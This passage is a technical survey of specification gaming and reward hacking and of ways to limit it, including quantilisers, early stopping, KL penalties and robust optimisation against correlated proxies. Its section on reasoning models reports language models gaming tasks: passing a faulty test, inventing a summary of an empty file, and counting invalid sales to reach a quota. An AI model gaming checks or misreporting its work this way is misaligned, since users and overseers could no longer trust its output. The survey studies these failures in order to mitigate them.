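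Dividing immorality by progress also causes problems, because these agents make so little progress. If the random agent had collected another 0.88% of the points without doing more harm, its immorality per unit of progress would have halved. In the game Starcross, the trained agent had an immorality score of 10.76 and slightly negative progress, so the ratio is a large negative number with no useful meaning.

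The ratio also depends on when an episode ends. Within an episode, immorality builds up steadily while progress slows down, so each further bit of progress comes with more immorality. These trends allow an estimate of how the agents would compare at equal progress. The trained agent passes the random agent's 0.88% after about a quarter of its own total progress, which takes at most about a quarter of the episode because progress is fastest at the start. By then the trained agent's immorality would be at most about 0.75, compared with 2.75 for the random agent's full episode.

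The trained agent could take up to 100 actions per episode. The random agent presumably had the same limit, since it uses the same source of commands, so the figures to compare are the totals of 3.13 and 2.75, which make the random agent look slightly better. The heuristic agent did less harm than either, even though it could take up to 300 actions, but it made no more progress than the random agent.

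The filter blocks commands that a separate language model judges immoral. With it, the trained agent did 31% less harm than the random agent and kept almost all of its progress. In these games, adding even a rough measure of what the points leave out removed the random agent's small advantage in total harm.

### Specification gaming in reasoning models

Language models can also score well by doing something their users didn't intend, which researchers call specification gaming. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings in which a model can do this. In one, the model has to write a program that passes a set of tests, but one test expects the wrong answer. In another, it has to summarise an article, but the file is empty and the evaluation checks only that a summary exists in the right format.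 In a third, it has to record a company's sales and can reach its quota only by including invalid ones.

They used these settings to study reinforcement learning for reasoning, in which a model works through problems in writing and is rewarded for correct final answers, mostly in mathematics and coding. They compared four pairs of models, and the second model in each pair was a version of the first with this extra training.

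The second model gamed its task more often in all four pairs, with increases of 32% to 170% relative to the first model's rate. The smallest increase was in the OLMo pair, whose first model had already learned to imitate the written reasoning of other reasoning models. The next smallest, at 56%, was between DeepSeek V3 and R1. On average, the extra training raised the rate by 43% in non-coding settings and by 301% in coding settings. Reinforcement learning on coding problems may have rewarded similar exploits, although Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not separate this from a more general effect of learning to reason.

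These experiments compare more optimisation with less. The first model in each pair is a capable language model already trained on a vast amount of text, so it behaves very differently from a random agent. Gaming the task also takes skill in some settings. The models without the extra training had more trouble making progress in complicated settings, such as the one with the empty file, and a model that doesn't get far enough to submit any answers can't submit an invented one. Some of the increase may therefore come from greater ability rather than a greater tendency to cheat.

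A random agent's results can be estimated from the rules. Two of the eight settings are multiple-choice. In one, the model learns that a particular wrong answer will score highly, and a random agent would pick it from the four options 25% of the time. In the other, the model chooses between a harmful action with a high reward and a harmless one with a low reward, so a random agent would choose the harmful action 50% of the time. Two more settings measure whether the model treats similar situations differently, for example by asking satisfied customers for a rating more often than angry ones. A random agent would treat them alike and score about zero. The other four require working code or a valid series of commands, which random output would almost never produce. Averaged over all eight settings, a random agent would game its task about 9% of the time.

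A random agent would also do almost none of the work. Its programs would not run, and its customers would get no help. An agent can have a low rate of specification gaming and still be useless, just as a random player does little harm in a text game because it makes little progress. Finding out whether reasoning training made the models worse than a random agent, or even worse than they were before it, would require measuring how useful and how harmful their work was overall, and the rate of gaming covers only part of this.

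More reasoning at the time of use had a weaker effect than the extra training. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested six models at low and high reasoning effort, and all six gamed their tasks more often at high effort. For three models, the difference was within the margin of error. But every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced the rate. The two Claude models had their highest or joint-highest rates with no reasoning, so searching less for high-scoring answers did not reliably make the models safer.

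In the setting with the empty file, a simple policy of skipping every empty file would do better than gaming the task, because it would never invent a summary. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told the models to skip any task they couldn't solve, Grok 4 invented an answer 7% of the time and every other model did so less than 3% of the time. Permission to give up worked less well in the coding settings, where the models had to notice that a test was wrong. That is much harder to turn into a simple rule than checking whether a file is empty.

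## Policies between random and optimal

Moderate optimisation of a proxy often earns more true reward than no optimisation or full maximisation. The three answers in the first section show why. The base policy usually gives answer A, worth 0.9, or answer B, worth 0.6. It gives the exploit, answer C, only 2% of the time. Mild optimisation mainly replaces B with A, because the proxy scores B well below the other two. A and C have almost the same proxy score, so C replaces A only when optimisation is strong.

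| How the agent chooses | Expected true value |
|---|---|
| One sample from the base policy | 0.743 |
| Best-scoring of four samples | 0.844 |
| Maximises the proxy minus a penalty for departing from the base policy | 0.862 |
| Random pick from the top-scoring half of the base policy's answers | 0.880 |
| Maximises the proxy | 0.400 |

The middle three rows use settings at or close to the best for each method. A designer who knew the true values could find those settings, but wouldn't need a proxy. The wrong setting can remove the whole benefit. For example, a random pick from the top 2% always gives C. In practice the designer has to know something else in advance, which differs by method.

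### Picking at random from the top fraction

An agent that picks at random from the top-scoring part of a base policy is a quantiliser. Jessica Taylor proposed the design at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it. A quantiliser with fraction q works as follows:

1. It takes the options that the base policy might choose, each with its probability D(a).
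2. It ranks them by proxy return.
3. It goes down the ranking until the probabilities add up to q.
4. It picks one of these options at random, keeping their relative probabilities.

The options in the top fraction share a probability of q under the base policy and a probability of 1 under the quantiliser. The quantiliser therefore chooses any option with probability at most D(a)/q. Now suppose that each option has a hidden cost c(a), meaning harm that the proxy leaves out, and that this cost is never negative. Then

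expected hidden cost ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) × c(a) = (1/q) × (expected hidden cost of the base policy).

The expected hidden harm is at most ten times that of the base policy when q = 0.1, and at most a hundred times when q = 0.01. The designers need an upper limit on the average harm the base policy causes, but they don't have to foresee what that harm will be.

One of MIRI's examples is an agent whose goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. Suppose the base policy imitates human traders, whose plans make profits spread evenly between 0 and 10. One plan in 10,000 causes a crash that costs 1,000, and the plans that cause crashes are the most profitable.

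| Policy | Average profit | Chance of a crash | Expected value after crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 5 | 0.01% | 4.9 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.14 | 9.3 | 0.07% | 8.6 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.1 | 9.5 | 0.1% | 8.5 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.02 | 9.9 | 0.5% | 4.9 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.01 | 9.95 | 1% | −0.05 |
| Maximiser | 10 | 100% | −990 |

The best fraction q here is about 0.14, and below 0.02 the quantiliser does worse than the traders it imitates. The harmful plans are all at the top of the ranking, which is the worst case, so expected cost rises by the full factor of 1/q. If they were spread evenly through the ranking, quantilising would not raise the chance of a crash.

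Best-of-n selection has a similar guarantee. The winner is one of n draws, so its expected hidden cost can't exceed the expected total for all n, which is n times that of a single draw. But a quantiliser gets more proxy reward for the same limit on cost. In the trading example, the best of ten plans makes an average profit of 9.1, compared with 9.5 for a quantiliser with q = 0.1. Taylor proved that no strategy with the same limit can get a higher expected proxy reward. A strategy that makes any option more than 1/q times as likely as under the base policy would break the limit if all the harm came from that option. The highest proxy reward therefore comes from giving the top options as much probability as the limit allows, as a quantiliser does.

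### Dangerous and useless base policies

The guarantee is only as good as the base policy. Suppose the base policy imitates reckless traders, and one in five of its plans crashes the market. Its expected value is then −195. A quantiliser with q = 0.5 causes a crash 40% of the time, for an expected value of about −390. With q = 0.2 or less, it causes a crash every time. An agent that made no trades would do better than all of these.

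Uniformly random actions can be a safe base policy but useless for quantilising. A random agent with four options at each step completes a task that requires one specific sequence of ten actions about once in a million attempts. A quantiliser that completed the task reliably would need a q of about one in a million, which allows the hidden cost to rise a millionfold. If a single harmful sequence of ten actions scored higher than the task, this quantiliser would choose it, as a maximiser would.

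Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, regard the main problem with quantilisers as finding a base policy that is safe to sample from but whose top 1% of actions will probably solve the task. They also compare quantilisers with satisficers, which accept any plan that is good enough. A satisficer that needs a 99.9% chance of making at least 1,234,567 paper clips might accept the first plan it considers, which could be to make as many as physically possible. A quantiliser would rarely choose such a plan if the base policy almost never did. Similarly, if the base policy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of building a maximiser to do the work, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so.

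Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee. If an agent quantilises each of ten actions separately with q = 0.1, a sequence of ten actions can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the base policy. Choosing a whole policy at the start keeps the factor at ten, but the agent must then rank policies instead of actions. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to decisions over time and gives a polynomial-time algorithm, under the assumption that costs at different times are independent.

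### When a few states have false rewards

Everitt and colleagues prove an upper limit on the regret of the quantiliser from their gridworld, which picks among the states whose observed reward is at least δ. They assume that:

- at most a share p of the states have false rewards;
- the agent can reach every state and stay in any of them;
- for every δ, at most a share δ of the states have a true reward below δ.

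By the last assumption, at least a share 1 − δ of the states are worth δ or more. In the worst case, every state with a false reward is among the candidates and is worth nothing. The quantiliser's expected true reward per step is therefore at least

δ × (1 − p / (1 − δ)).

This is highest when δ = 1 − √p. No policy can earn more than 1 per step, so the regret per step is at most

1 − (1 − √p)².

If 0.1% of the states have false rewards, the quantiliser's best threshold is 0.968 and its regret is at most about 0.06. Under the same assumptions, a maximiser's worst-case regret is close to 1, and a random agent's is at most one half, however many states have false rewards. The bound on the quantiliser's regret rises to 0.19 if 1% of the states have false rewards, and passes one half at about 8.6%. Above that level, the random agent has the better guarantee, although the quantiliser may still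 do better in practice.

Randomising helps because the false rewards are in the states that a maximiser prefers. Everitt and colleagues point out that randomising would achieve nothing if false rewards occurred at random. They compare it to shuffling the input to the sorting algorithm Quicksort, which can be very slow on some orderings. Shuffling makes such an ordering unlikely, whatever order the items arrived in.

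Most agents can't earn a high reward by staying in one state. A quantiliser could pick among high-scoring policies instead, but many of these might get their reward from the same state, whose reward is false. Everitt and colleagues' general version therefore requires the policies to get their reward from separate sets of states, and favours policies that get it from more states. Its guarantee is weak when an agent spends most of its time travelling. If each policy spends only a tenth of its time in rewarding states, the limit on regret is at least 0.9. The agent must also estimate the value of every fixed policy, so Everitt and colleagues describe this version as unsuitable for practical use.

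They are more hopeful about the boat race, where a quantiliser could probably give up about 20% of the score and choose from a wide range of winning policies.

### Carey's experiments

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) considers hidden effects that can be good as well as bad. Suppose half of the base policy's plans have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and half have a hidden cost of 1,000, so the base policy seems harmless on average. If the costly plans have the higher proxy scores, a quantiliser with q = 0.5 chooses only costly plans. Carey proves that if hidden benefits and costs have no limit, only exact imitation of the base policy guarantees anything. If costs have a limit but benefits don't, either maximising or imitating gives the best guarantee, depending on how large the costs can be.

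A companion post, *When to use quantilization*, argues that a fully general, autonomous task should be treated as the case without limits, because its effects could spread very far in either direction. Quantilising would then have no guarantee. The post also notes that imitation is best when the proxy scores all options about equally, because departing from the base policy then gains nothing and may do harm.

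Carey tested quantilisers in three environments, with recordings of human play as the base policy:

- In Mountain Car, the true reward favours reaching the finish quickly, while the proxy measures how far right the car is. The optimiser parked on the right-hand hill instead of finishing.
- In Hopper, a one-legged robot earns true reward for staying up and moving forward, but the proxy measures how far it leans forward. The optimiser leaned and fell over.
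- In Video Pinball, the proxy is the game's score, and the true reward deducts points for trapping the ball between two bumpers. The optimiser trapped the ball.

The quantilisers were neural networks that learned to imitate only the recordings with the highest proxy scores, with cutoffs ranging from the top half to the top 1%. They earned more true reward than the optimiser in all three environments, but only one, the top 1% quantiliser (q = 0.01) in Hopper, clearly beat a network that imitated all the recordings. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilisers did somewhat worse than that network. The results are clearer evidence of the danger of maximising these proxies than of a benefit from quantilising.

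The guarantee applied only in Video Pinball, because trapping the ball can only lower the true reward. It may not have helped more because the networks had very little data to learn from. The top 1% is about 38 recordings in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball. Carey also points out that the networks only approximate an ideal quantiliser.

### Stopping early

Training usually starts near random behaviour and moves gradually towards the policy that maximises the proxy, so designers can also get an intermediate policy by stopping early. Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for when to stop. The rule requires an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, treated as directions in the space of visit shares.

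Training raises proxy return fastest when it moves along the proxy's direction. A step of the same length at an angle φ to that direction raises proxy return cos φ times as much. Return under a true reward within an angle θ of the proxy can fall only if φ + θ is more than 90 degrees, that is, if cos φ is less than sin θ. The rule is therefore to stop training when proxy return rises, per unit of distance, at less than sin θ times the fastest possible rate.

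In the three-state environment from the section on decisions over time, the proxy and the true reward are 7.6 degrees apart, so the rule stops training when the rate falls below 13% of the maximum. Training begins at the full rate and slows to 58% on the edge that leads to "always move", the best policy. On the next edge, towards "prepare for ever", the rate would be 3.5%, so the rule stops training at the best policy.

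Any θ between about 2 and 35 degrees would give the same result here. A larger θ would stop training sooner, at a true return of 0.98 instead of 1.12, and a smaller one would let it continue to "prepare for ever", which earns −1. Underestimating the angle is the more dangerous mistake, and Karwowski and colleagues warn that the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. They suggest estimating the angle from the method and data that produced the proxy, or from expert judgements of the true reward.

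If θ is large enough, true return never falls during training, so an agent that starts from the random policy can't end up worse than random. In tests on the randomly generated environments, the rule prevented every fall but caused the average loss of 10% to 44% mentioned earlier, which was smaller when the angle was small. In most runs full optimisation would have caused no fall, so stopping early could not help and often reduced reward. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a fall is essential. It also requires an estimate of how often the agent visits each state, which is resource-intensive and noisy in large environments.

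### Penalties for departing from the base policy

Developers of language models usually add a penalty to the proxy instead. After training a reward model on human judgements, they train the language model to maximise

expected proxy reward − β × KL,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new policy from the base policy: the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become. The policy that maximises this multiplies the base probability of each answer by e raised to the power (proxy score / β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A large β leaves the base policy almost unchanged, and a β close to zero gives the maximiser.

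With the three answers above, true value peaks at 0.862 when β is about 0.035. As β decreases further, true value drops back to the base policy's 0.743 at β = 0.0083 and falls below that of a uniform pick among the answers at β = 0.006. A designer who didn't know how far the proxy overrated C couldn't tell which of these settings was safe.

Kwa and colleagues prove that the KL penalty can fail completely if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. For any target, some policy has an expected proxy reward above that target and a KL divergence from the base policy as close to zero as desired. Such a policy behaves like the base policy almost all the time, but very occasionally gives an answer whose reward the proxy enormously overestimates.

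For example, suppose the base policy's errors exceed x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1. Raising the probability of an error above a million from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵ adds about 15 to the expected proxy reward, at a KL of only about 0.0003. Using even larger and rarer errors gives the same gain at a smaller KL. If the errors instead followed an exponential distribution with mean 1, a similar change would add about 10 to the proxy reward at a KL of about 10, and using rarer errors would not lower the KL.

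The new policy differs from the base policy in about one answer in 100,000, so its average true value hardly changes if true value is bounded. This is another example of what Kwa and colleagues call "catastrophic Goodhart". But the rare answers have become 10¹³ times as likely, and if they also do great hidden harm, the new policy could be much worse than the base policy. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 could make them at most ten times as likely.

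The theorem shows that such policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues accept that training may find others that also score highly. They think failure is more likely if developers hold the KL at a fixed value. Once proxy reward is very high, the most efficient way to raise it further is to make the rare exploits more extreme and let ordinary answers get worse. A proxy with an upper limit would prevent the failure, but limiting the reward can introduce a new error. For example, capped rewards would give a stock-trading agent no incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses. The KL penalty works if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. Under those conditions, if true value has no upper limit, it grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

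Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha, to find out which case applies in practice. The rewards of the random samples described earlier mostly looked light-tailed, but sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score as highly as possible. A policy that gave the best sequence 1% of the time would have a KL of about 13 from the chat model, but its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. The exploit in the theorem requires the reverse, a large rise in average reward for a small KL.

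The search covered only a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so it can't rule out heavy tails. Light tails also aren't enough for safety if errors depend on true quality. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on imperfect reward models has worked as well as it has.

Laidlaw and colleagues penalise differences in the states and actions that a policy visits instead of differences in its action probabilities. Their objective is

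proxy return − σ√(1 − r²) × √χ²,

where the correlation r, the proxy's standard deviation σ and the measure of departure χ² are those of their lower bound. Maximising it gives the highest gain that the bound can guarantee. The weaker the correlation, the more closely the agent has to follow the base policy. The designers therefore need an estimate of r and a base policy that already visits the states a good policy would need.

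### Training against every plausible true reward

A method published in April 2026 starts from the same correlation but trains the agent against the worst true reward consistent with it. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* considers every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy under the base policy. For any policy, the researchers derive a formula for the lowest true return that these functions allow. With g for the gain in proxy return over the base policy, divided by σ, the gain in true return is at least

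r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²),

in units of the true reward's standard deviation. The agent learns to maximise this lower limit.

The limit is tighter than Laidlaw and colleagues' because it subtracts g² from χ². A policy must depart somewhat from the base policy to gain any proxy reward, and the new formula allows for this. In the three-state environment, with the random policy as the base, it raises the guaranteed gain of "always move" from 0.46 to 0.54, close to the actual 0.57. For "prepare for ever", the new limit is −1.55, which equals the actual change. An agent that maximised this limit would not choose to prepare for ever, even though that policy has the highest proxy return.

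The researchers tested the method in the traffic, epidemic, glucose and tomato simulators and on a language model. It had better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty and remained competitive on the true reward. In the test on sampled rewards in the traffic and epidemic simulators, the new method had the highest average and the least variation across a wide range of correlations, while the base policy came last. The base policy's results varied little in the traffic simulator but more than any other policy's in the epidemic simulator. On the language model, averaging several reward models improved only slightly on the base policy and had a lower worst-case return than the new method.

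A variant assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration in traffic. This assumption rules out implausible worst cases and shows which features a policy neglects. The variant did best when the worst case involved only those features, but did less well when the true reward included other features.

These tests favour the method in two ways. The sampled rewards all satisfied the correlation condition that the method assumes. The worst-case scores also left out any run in which the agent did something the base policy never does, although the formula puts no limit on the harm in such cases. The researchers instead reported how often this happened. It happened much less when they did more training of the network that compares the agent's visits with the base policy's. The extra training also improved the results of Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty.

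Nobody has a reliable way to choose r when the true reward is unknown. The researchers trained agents with several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return, which was 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the epidemic and 0.9 for glucose. If the chosen r is higher than the real correlation, the agent may score worse under the true reward than under any reward it trained against, and so may do worse than the base policy.
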